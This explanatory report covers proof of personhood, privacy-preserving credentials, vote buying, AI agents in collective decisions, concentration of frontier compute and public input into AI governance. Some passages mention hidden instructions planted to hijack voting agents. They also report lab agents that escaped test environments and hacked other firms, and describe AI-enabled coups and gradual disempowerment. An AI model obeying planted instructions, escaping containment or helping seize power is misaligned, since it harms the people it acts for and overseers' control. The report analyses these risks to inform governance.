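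The largest private scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the person then holds a unique identifier on their phone. When World launched in 2023, it aimed to verify a billion people. By April 2026 it had verified almost 18 million, according to InternetUA (2026), citing Business Insider. Its app had nearly 40 million users early that year, according to Biometric Update, so most of them had not visited an Orb. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that users still need an Orb to prove they are human.

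Several regulators have acted against World:

- **Thailand.** In November 2025, the authorities ordered it to stop operating and delete over 1.2 million iris records, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*.
- **Colombia.** A regulator ordered its permanent closure and the deletion of its iris data in October 2025. Nearly two million people had registered there, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The companies appealed and lost, and the order became final in June 2026, as Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation and Tools for Humanity* explains.
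- **Spain.** In February 2026, the data protection authority warned that a planned relaunch in Barcelona could break privacy law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* stresses that this was neither a fine nor a finding of wrongdoing. World postponed the relaunch anyway, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

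These orders expose a conflict between protecting people's privacy and stopping them from enrolling twice. To catch repeat enrollments, a biometric system has to compare each newcomer with everybody who enrolled before. If the company deletes someone's iris data and keeps no other trace of them, they could enroll again elsewhere.

Biometric matching is also imprecise. India's Aadhaar system has issued biometric identities to more than a billion people. Ford cites estimates that the system wrongly accepts between 0.035% and 0.1% of duplicate registrations, and infers that hundreds of thousands of its records may be duplicates. In India, people who are wrongly rejected can lose access to essential services.

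Ford's own proposal, the pseudonym party, needs neither documents nor biometrics. Organisers hold events in many places at once, a few times a year. Anyone may enter an enclosed area until a set time. After that, people may only leave, and each has one anonymous code scanned on the way out. Because the events are simultaneous, nobody can attend two of them to collect a second code.

These events come close to meeting the conditions that Douceur considered unrealistic for computers. Everyone has one body, however rich they are, and the events test everyone at the same time. But people who are ill, in prison or at work would miss out, and a dishonest organiser could scan extra codes. Ford relies on witnesses and recordings to prevent that. Recordings are weaker evidence now that AI can fake them, so the witnesses would have to include people from outside the town. Ford describes the idea as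 ongoing research, and it has not had a large trial.

### Proving "one person, not yet counted here"

The record of a person's votes needs protection, regardless of who first verified that person. Adler and Hitzig's team, which included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, set two requirements for personhood credentials: each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can link the holder's activity on different services, even if the services and the issuer work together.

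This relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend knows that the balls have different colours but not what colour either one is.

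One common way to build a personhood credential works like this:

1. The person's phone picks a long random number and keeps it secret. It also computes a "fingerprint" of the number, using a calculation that nobody can reverse in practice.
2. The issuer checks that the person has not enrolled before and adds the fingerprint to a public list. The issuer never sees the secret number.
3. When the person votes in a poll, the phone combines the secret number with the poll's name and computes a pseudonym from them.
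4. The phone sends the vote, the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym comes from a secret number whose fingerprint is on the list. The proof doesn't reveal which fingerprint it is.
5. The poll's software checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym among those it has already counted. If it is new, the vote counts.

Someone who tries to vote twice produces the same pseudonym both times, so the software rejects the second vote. In a different poll the same person gets a different pseudonym, and nobody without the secret number can connect the two.

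If someone loses their phone and the issuer replaces their secret number in the middle of a poll, they get a new pseudonym and could vote again. A poll therefore has to finalise its list before voting starts, as elections do with the electoral register.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful. A person could then hold a few credentials but not thousands. That limit is enough to stop a swarm of accounts from flooding a forum, but it doesn't guarantee equal votes. Suppose a poll accepts three issuers and a plan is ahead by 1,100 votes to 900. If 101 of its opponents use all three credentials and everybody else uses one, the opponents get 202 extra votes and win by 1,102 to 1,100. The poll could avoid this by accepting only one issuer, but that issuer would then decide who can vote.

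### Identity from overlapping groups

Tang and Weyl distrust identity systems that rely on a single biometric measurement. They argue in their book that a system that collects enough data to be secure can become a surveillance tool, while one that collects very little can establish hardly anything about a person.

Their alternative relies on what other people already know about someone. An employer, a former classmate, a doctor and a football club each know part of a person's life. As Simmel observed, hardly any two people belong to exactly the same social circles, so several of these contacts can together identify a person even though none of them knows everything about that person. If someone loses access to an account, a few of them can confirm who owns it.

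Having overlapping groups vouch for a person suits account recovery better than voting. A vote requires evidence that a person has not already registered under another name, which these groups are poor at providing. A woman's colleagues could honestly vouch for one account and the members of her church for another. The two groups may never have met, so neither would notice. To catch her, someone would have to compare the membership of every group. The groups could encrypt their lists first, but they would still need a common fact to match, such as a national identity number or an iris scan.

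The correlation discounts that Tang and Weyl favour would not catch someone whose two accounts shared no groups and voted differently on minor issues. The formula would treat the accounts as independent people and give both nearly full weight.

Limits on vouching don't solve the problem. If newcomers need three members to vouch for them and each member may vouch for three people, three false members can bring in three more, who can bring in another three, without end. If each member may vouch for only two people, the false members eventually can't bring in anyone else, but neither can the honest ones, and a network that began with 1,000 founders could never grow beyond 3,000 members.

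Institutions such as universities could vouch for many more people, because they run their own checks. But requiring several groups to vouch for each person would still exclude isolated people, and AI personas could join online communities and gradually gain their support.

### Renting a vote

None of these methods stops people from selling or lending a genuine credential. Suppose again that a plan is ahead by 1,100 votes to 900. Someone who rents 201 credentials from people who had not intended to vote can defeat it by 1,101 to 1,100. At $20 each, that would cost $4,020. A company that would lose $1 million under the plan could pay almost $5,000 for each credential and still spend less than it would lose. If the lenders would otherwise have voted for the plan, 101 credentials would be enough, because each one moves a vote from one side to the other.

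Privacy also protects whoever buys credentials, because the pseudonyms reveal nothing about their owners and 201 rented credentials look exactly like 201 citizens. Adler and colleagues worry about "authentication farms", businesses that would lend real people's credentials to bots. They suggest making credentials expire or requiring holders to prove regularly that they still have them. This would make permanent sales less attractive, but people could still rent out their credentials for an afternoon between checks.

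People would hesitate to lend a credential that also gave access to their bank account. But Ford cites research on leasing identities through secure hardware, which might let owners rent out a single use of a credential and keep control of its other uses. He also warns that programs running on a blockchain could buy votes automatically.

Polling booths limit vote buying because a buyer can't see how the seller votes. Any system that lets people vote elsewhere, digital or not, loses some of that protection. Officials ordered a new election in North Carolina after a fraud involving postal ballots.

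An online poll could let people change their votes until it closes, so a buyer could not be sure the seller would keep the purchased vote. A buyer who votes in the last minute or holds the seller's phone would get around this.

Choosing participants by lot is a stronger defence. If organisers draw 100 people from a million credential holders, someone who has rented 201 credentials can expect to control about 0.02 of a seat. The organisers can also meet all 100 people in person. These are good reasons to prefer a citizens' assembly to an open online vote when a lot of money is at stake.

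### When people send agents

A credential shows that a person exists, but not that the person made the decision. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes software that World released in 2026 to connect agents with verified people. Someone who has visited an Orb can register one or more agents, and each agent can prove to a website that it acts for a unique human without revealing who that person is.

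World's example of the problem is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Blockchain News, a few people used large numbers of agents there to promote particular crypto tokens and distort measures of popularity. AgentKit lets a website see which agents belong to the same person. Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained* describes a service that offers each person three free uses, so someone with 100 agents still gets only three.

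The same approach would work for votes. People could use any number of agents in a poll if all of a person's agents produced the same pseudonym and only one vote per pseudonym counted. A discussion would also need a limit on the total amount each person's agents could write, since one person's 100 agents could otherwise drown out everyone else. World has promoted AgentKit mainly for purchases and bookings, so its use in collective decisions remains untested.

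Agents also need clear limits on their authority. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025) argues that people need ways to delegate authority explicitly, and that agents should be identifiable as AI. For a vote, the owner could sign a digital permission that names the agent, the poll, what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The poll's software would check the signature and a list of withdrawn permissions. Withdrawing permission would not undo a vote the agent had already cast, so the owner would also need a way to replace that vote.

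In the current version of AgentKit, users link an agent through a web interface and a digital key, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*. Keys can leak. An agent that takes part in deliberation also has to read what strangers write, and some of it may contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent. An opponent could use such instructions to change a vote without persuading anyone.

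Delegation can also concentrate power. Germany's Pirate Party let members pass their votes to others online, and one delegate ended up with an outsize share of the votes, apparently by accident. Ford attributes this partly to software that made each member choose a single delegate, and he suggests letting people split their vote among several.

If most people's agents ran on one company's model, the company could hold similar power without appearing as a delegate. In the 1,100 to 900 poll, a software update that switched 101 agents from the winning side to the losing side would reverse the result, even though every vote still came from an agent with a verified owner. People could guard against this by approving each vote themselves, at least on important questions.

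It is less clear who answers for an agent that breaks the rules. A website that sees only a pseudonym can block the owner and all the owner's other agents, but it can't sue or fine someone whose name it doesn't know. Blocking may be enough when an agent breaks the rules of a poll, but not when it causes serious harm. The website could also demand a legal name, or the credential's issuer could keep names and disclose them if a court orders it. Either option would give up some of the anonymity that makes personhood credentials attractive.

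### Who decides who counts?

As more services accept a personhood credential, it becomes more useful and people become less willing to rent it out. World has signed deals with Tinder, Zoom and Docusign, and PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports that World wants to extend its identity system to organisations, consumers and AI agents. If one credential were necessary for work, dating, banking and voting, whoever controlled it could exclude a person from all of them. In *The iris business in Latin America* (2026), the Latin American rights group Derechos Digitales asks who controls the proof that we are human, and under what guarantees.

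The controller could be a state as well as a company. In 2024, Adler and colleagues pointed to a Chinese proposal for a national system linking people's online activity to their legal identities. They fear that other countries will adopt intrusive systems if bots overwhelm the internet before anyone has built an alternative that protects privacy. If Colombia had used World for public votes, a well-meant ruling about data protection would have taken away the credentials of nearly two million people.

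Plurality would then have created the kind of central control point it wants to avoid. Douceur's result does not make this inevitable, because each count needs one authoritative list, but different counts can use different lists. A city could use its electoral register, a trade union its membership roll and a profession its licences. Each could issue credentials that work only for its own decisions. A person who lost one credential would not lose all the others. This arrangement also fits Tang and Weyl's picture of people as members of many groups.

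Whoever keeps a list could still add invented people, and because the system is private, nobody could pick out their votes afterwards. Publishing the fingerprints would at least let outsiders notice if a town of 50,000 adults had 60,000 credentials.

No such list exists for decisions that concern the whole world. A global poll could combine the registers of nearly 200 governments, but some governments might invent citizens to gain votes. It could instead rely on a single issuer such as World, which has so far verified about 0.2% of humanity.

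## Can public deliberation constrain whoever controls frontier compute?

Even if a count of real people is perfect, no one is obliged to act on the result. The companies that control frontier compute (the very large stocks of chips and data centres needed to train and run the most capable AI models) might ignore it. If such a company rejected a limit that most people wanted, a Polis report or a citizens' assembly could not directly stop it.

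### Who controls the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

The developers of the best-known models are often tenants. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading lab was using in December 2025:

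| Lab | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million had been sold worldwide and perhaps 16 million were in operation, so the labs had about 31% of the first total or 38% of the second. These estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million), and the labs have grown since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

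Whoever runs a frontier lab decides what to train, how the model should behave, who may use it, and whether to release it or keep it for internal use. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training instead of serving customers, and outsiders see little of that work. The owners of the chips can exert cruder control by no longer renting them out.

This concentration lets a few managers make choices that affect billions of people, but it also leaves a regulator with fewer companies to oversee. Bostrom's hardest cases involve unknown people with cheap weapons, whereas a law on frontier training would have to bind at most a few dozen companies, all with known locations and very high electricity use. This advantage shrinks if freely downloadable models stay only months behind the best, as Kapoor and Narayanan say they do.

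### Degrees of influence

Suppose a citizens' assembly recommends that no lab release a new model until outside experts have tested it. A lab could ignore the recommendation or publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. It could also have promised beforehand to do whatever the assembly decided. A law could make that promise a legal duty and let a regulator or court punish the lab for breaking it. In Taiwan, successful petitioners on the Join platform get a public answer, while the country's fraud law lets the state fine companies that disobey it.

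In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose a scale of "Democracy Levels" for such arrangements. They took the idea from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, in which control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | How the persuasion rules come about |
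| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs the company, which chose when to ask and what about | The company interprets the public's recommendations |
| 2 | Writes a specific decision that applies by default | The company adopts the public's rules unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The public's rules apply unless they are infeasible |
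| 4 | Starts automatically and binds the company | A set event, such as the planned release of a model, triggers the process |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | The public process controls what triggers a review |

The scale measures how much of a decision the company has given away, but not how easily the company could take it back. A promise and a legal duty can both count as Level 3, although a promise is much easier to abandon. Ovadya and colleagues assess this through separate "dimensions", including whether the company can legally bind itself and whether outside watchdogs hold it to its commitments. Other dimensions cover the public process, including whether participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving a poor process more power, since that can commit a company to a bad decision.

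Meta has tried binding decisions and public representation separately. Its Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at Level 4, but the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company's decisions, so they reach Level 1.

### Two experiments in asking the public

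In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited members of the public to write principles for an AI model. A summary of the exercise, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that a small number of developers set the values of today's models. The experiment used constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

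1. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard or talked about generative AI.
2. Participants used a version of Polis in which they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, meaningless or irrelevant, which left 275.
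4. They took the statements with the highest Polis scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's.

The lowest-scoring statement included in the public constitution scored 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, and the score multiplies their rates of agreement, so a statement that about 85% of each group agreed with would score about 0.72. The constitution therefore contains points that large majorities of both groups supported and leaves out most of what divided them.

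The researchers also set the limits of the exercise. For example, they dropped a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the model's principles could not give it the means to do so. That was a fair technical reason, but the researchers asked participants only how a chatbot should behave, so participants had no say over what the company should build or when to release it.

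The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well in language and maths. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter in positive terms where the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

Anthropic used the model trained on the public's principles only for research. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one clause from the public's list to help train a model it released. They describe the experiment as arguably a move from Level 0 to Level 1. It could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them.

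OpenAI first paid others to experiment, through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, and then ran its own exercise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and gave their reasons. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The participants did not read the Spec, but their rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the ranking model's earlier training had included data on human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

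Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI published an account of these decisions along with the data, so participants got a public answer. It did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also warned that it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override.

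This is Level 1 too. OpenAI says it is still investing in such exercises, but reaching Level 2 would take more than a company's consent, because the public would also have to produce rules precise enough to apply as written. In an early experiment by Anthis and colleagues, AI agents representing simulated people drafted policies on swarms of AI agents. They agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions, so the researchers changed the task to dividing a budget, which forced real disagreement. Text that everyone accepts so quickly probably leaves the hard choices to whoever applies it.

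### Who wrote Claude's constitution?

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a 79-page account of how its Claude models should think and behave. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people, several Claude models and "many other contributors", and thanks external reviewers.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says that the company sought comments from people in different fields and traditions while writing the document. Anthropic has since held talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, hoping they might inform its work on Claude. One conversation led researchers to give Claude a tool for recalling its ethical commitments during a task, and misaligned behaviour became much less common in several internal tests. Consultation can evidently improve a model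 without transferring any power to the people consulted.

The general public had less influence. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to it. But the survey didn't give respondents a vote on the constitution. On the Democracy Levels scale, the process was closer to Level 0 than the 2023 experiment had been.

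The 2023 experiment showed that the public could write a constitution, and that only about half of it would overlap with Anthropic's. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) criticises the company's 2026 constitution for not mentioning the experiment and, in Abiri's view, incorporating none of its lessons. To say Anthropic ignored the evidence is slightly too strong, given the clause that reached a released model, but Abiri is right that the decision was Anthropic's. Publishing a constitution does not make the company accountable to the people the document affects, and a very thorough one can make open questions look settled. Lawfare also leaves open whether outside critics will get any real authority to amend the constitution.

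### Who can make a company comply?

The European Union now has some of the broadest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first case, in which agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and hacked other companies.

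The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law applies to such tests, because some think its research exemption covers them. If it does, the EU can regulate what a lab sells but not the most dangerous things it does beforehand. Formal investigations could open in December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

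The fines may not deter a large lab. If OpenAI's yearly sales equalled the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Losing European customers would probably cost much more. Meta gave way in Taiwan when fines threatened to exceed its profit there.

The US government has used its power to try to remove a company's limits. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* explains that Anthropic had signed a $200 million defence contract while ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the Pentagon directed that all its contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Abiri, no American company had received that label before.

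Courts have since disagreed about these designations. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

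The limits in this dispute were in a contract. Claude's constitution played no part, because it covers only Anthropic's general-access models. American forces kept using Claude during strikes on Iran in March, despite a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Abiri argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI helps to choose bombing targets, and that the decision should not depend on one chief executive's resolve.

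Elections give the public a say over the state. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely, though they would still need President Trump's signature. A local ballot measure could keep a data centre out of one town, but the company might build it in another.

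Employees have leverage over a lab for as long as it needs them. In 2018, protests by thousands of Google's staff led the company to decide not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, and by March 2026 Claude was running inside Palantir's Maven platform.

Customers can also switch to another provider. Ovadya and colleagues point out that this is hard once they have built an AI system into their products and services, as the Pentagon discovered.

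Deliberation has fed most directly into these powers in California. Engaged California, the programme that began with the Los Angeles fires, opened to every resident in May 2026 and asked them about AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a release from the governor's office, lists the three themes with the most support: accountability for companies that cause harm, protection from AI's demand for resources, and rules for safe use. The recommendations are supposed to help guide policy.

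A state can turn such advice into law, so the advice could have more force than anything a company collects for itself. But the main law in Governor Newsom's framework, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, before the statewide consultation began. The themes are also so broad that legislators would have to work out nearly all the details.

### Would public compute help?

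A government could also own some of the chips. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, and *A Roadmap for Governing AI* argues more generally that governing AI should include large investments in public goods. With enough public compute, universities and regulators could train and study models without a company's permission, and citizens could help decide how that compute is used.

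Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of the year.

More hardware would not be enough either. Tang (2026), in *Democratization*, calls a fair distribution of compute necessary but argues that if a country's own servers run models that reflect the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing, they are only terminals of a central authority. The country seems to control its data and chips, but it has given up what Tang calls "the sovereignty of alignment", the power to decide how the models behave. Tang thinks this might be worse than having no local chips, because local chips let the distant authority collect data in real time.

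Tang wants each society to measure the harms that AI causes there, and to keep a foreign model out of its schools and workplaces until the model stops causing them. Deliberation can help with part of this, since people can discuss which harms matter to them and how much. But the EU can threaten to exclude a model more effectively than a small country with no good substitute can. The small country could adapt a freely downloadable model to its own values, though it would still depend on somebody else to build the next one.

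### If rulers no longer need people

All this leverage depends on people being useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed humans to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over these roles, ordinary people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to fear or please voters. Ovadya and colleagues cite this argument when they warn that companies run mainly by AI could leave more and more people without economic or democratic influence.

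*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster and more deliberate route. Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. AI systems that obey one leader could replace them, and whoever builds the systems might hide whom they obey.

AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. If a plot needs 200 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it, it has only about a 2% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs five people, the chance is about 90%. Having many actors strengthens the case for a central controller when each could cause a disaster, but here it makes a controller's plot harder to carry out, because each extra person whose help is necessary can refuse.

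Askell and colleagues make the same argument about the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. Their answer is to train Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. This is worth doing, but it protects people only if the training works and the plotters have no other model. A company that controls its own training could train another, and Anthropic's constitution already allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it.

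No AI company is in this position yet. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies' chips, on employees who could work elsewhere, and on paying customers. The sceptical argument mainly concerns what happens as that dependence shrinks. If it is right, the public has to turn its wishes into enforceable law while companies and governments still need its cooperation, because an assembly that reports afterwards could have no effect, however good its recommendations are.

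### What deliberation can add

Supporters of deliberation can accept much of this but reply that both laws and resistance depend on people knowing what others want. For example, 100 engineers might each refuse to build a secret surveillance system only if they expected at least 30 colleagues to refuse too. They would all comply if each expected to be alone, but would all refuse if they learned how many of them objected, even though nobody had changed their mind about the system. Ovadya and colleagues also expect public deliberation to make companies more accountable by exposing the gap between what people want and what the companies do.

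An opinion poll can reveal a majority and costs less than deliberation, but deliberation has an advantage when the majority's view is vague or fragile. Nearly everyone may want safe AI, but a law has to specify who tests which models and what happens if one fails. In Taiwan's online assembly, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell sharply after discussion. Legislators who had relied on the first survey would have overestimated how firm their public support was.

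Consultation can also weaken the pressure for a law. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that sharing some decisions would hurt them much less than regulation, a forced break-up or the loss of public trust. That may persuade a company to start, but if a Level 1 exercise is enough to win the public's trust, the company has little reason to go further.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of the labs and national governments. Landemore thinks it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Independence would make the assembly harder to capture, but would also leave it without courts, inspectors or the power to bar a lab from a market. A lab that ignored the assembly's decision would face consequences only if a government chose to impose them.

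## Can citizens deliberate on AI governance across borders?

AI companies offer the same models in much of the world, but only a few governments can restrict how the companies build them. A Nigerian harmed by an American model has no vote in the United States. Most citizens' assemblies are also confined to one country. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from a November 2025 assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. Swiss authorities could adopt them, but the companies that train the most capable models are elsewhere. Members of Taiwan's online assembly raised the same difficulty when they asked how the state could punish foreign companies.

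In Fortune (2023), Tang, Andrew Sorota and the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global assembly to agree on a universal bill of rights and limits for AI. Local assemblies would turn these into policies for their own countries. Nobody appears to have convened a global citizens' assembly on AI yet, but companies and researchers have run smaller forums in several countries at once.

### How to build a transnational forum

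Organisers can hold parallel discussions in several countries and compare the results, or they can put people from different countries in the same discussion.

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, with parallel discussions in five countries. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a deliberative poll like Taiwan's, with a separate sample in each country. Participants discussed 19 proposals in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, in small groups with others from their own country. A control group of about 1,000 people answered the same surveys but did not deliberate. Meta received the results and published its own summary.

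This design avoids live translation and shows what informed people in each country think. But a Turkish participant never has to answer a Nigerian's objection, so although the forum can show that two countries agree, it doesn't help them settle a disagreement.

The 2021 Global Assembly brought 100 people from around the world together to deliberate on climate change. A computer picked 100 points on a world map, and local organisations recruited candidates near each one, sometimes by stopping people in the street. The members roughly matched the world's population in geography, income, age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change. According to the University of Canberra, about 70% earned less than $10 a day. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator, a notetaker and translators.

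### What people agreed on

The main international forums on AI and related technology have been these:

| Forum | Participants | Countries | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | 32 | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | How chatbots should treat users |
| Meta, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should treat users |
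| Six companies, November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How people should use AI agents |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 | More than 70 | Attitudes to AI |

People in the 2024 forum wanted to choose whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, instead of having the company switch memory on by default. They wanted to know when an agent was responding to their emotions. They were more willing to let agents help with personal relationships if the other person knew about it.

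The six companies in the 2025 forum were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants liked using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents suited to their culture, and preferred agents to ask about it rather than guess from their location or language.

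Some of what participants agreed on is concrete enough to build, such as an agent that asks for approval before it sends money. But the published findings don't settle which actions need approval or who pays when an agent makes a mistake. The forum's guiding questions were about using agents, not how powerful a system a company may train, which limits what we can learn from the agreement about catastrophic risk.

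The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues address the question of control more directly. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Many people are apparently more willing to respect AI's judgment than to give it power. Still, their agreement that AI should obey the rules doesn't establish how to test whether it will.

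The effects on policy are hard to trace. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. After the 2023 forum, a Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to use such results. Neither Stanford nor Meta reports that the six companies promised to follow the 2025 findings. Meta was the only one of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates of computing power to take part.

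### A warning from climate policy

The 2021 Global Assembly shows that governments can easily overlook a forum they did not ask for. Its members wrote a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the project, and its organisers gained access to both the official and public areas of the conference.

But no public authority had commissioned the assembly, and nobody had agreed beforehand how its conclusions would reach the negotiators. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the assembly had a modest influence on COP26, and two of the assembly's organisers say the same. Curato chaired a committee that advised the assembly, so the evaluation was not fully independent, but that connection makes an unflattering conclusion more believable.

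The assembly also had internal problems. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. Experts often spoke in recordings, so members could not question them. Members mostly called for fairer and faster action, and seldom challenged economic growth or doubted that climate change was real. Curato and colleagues suspect that the experts helped to limit the discussion in this way.

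Taking part was also much harder for some than for others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. When organisers asked members to discuss the results of COP26, English speakers had been able to read them beforehand, while others had to rely on translations during the call. One English speaker objected that this was unfair, and the facilitator gave the group more time.

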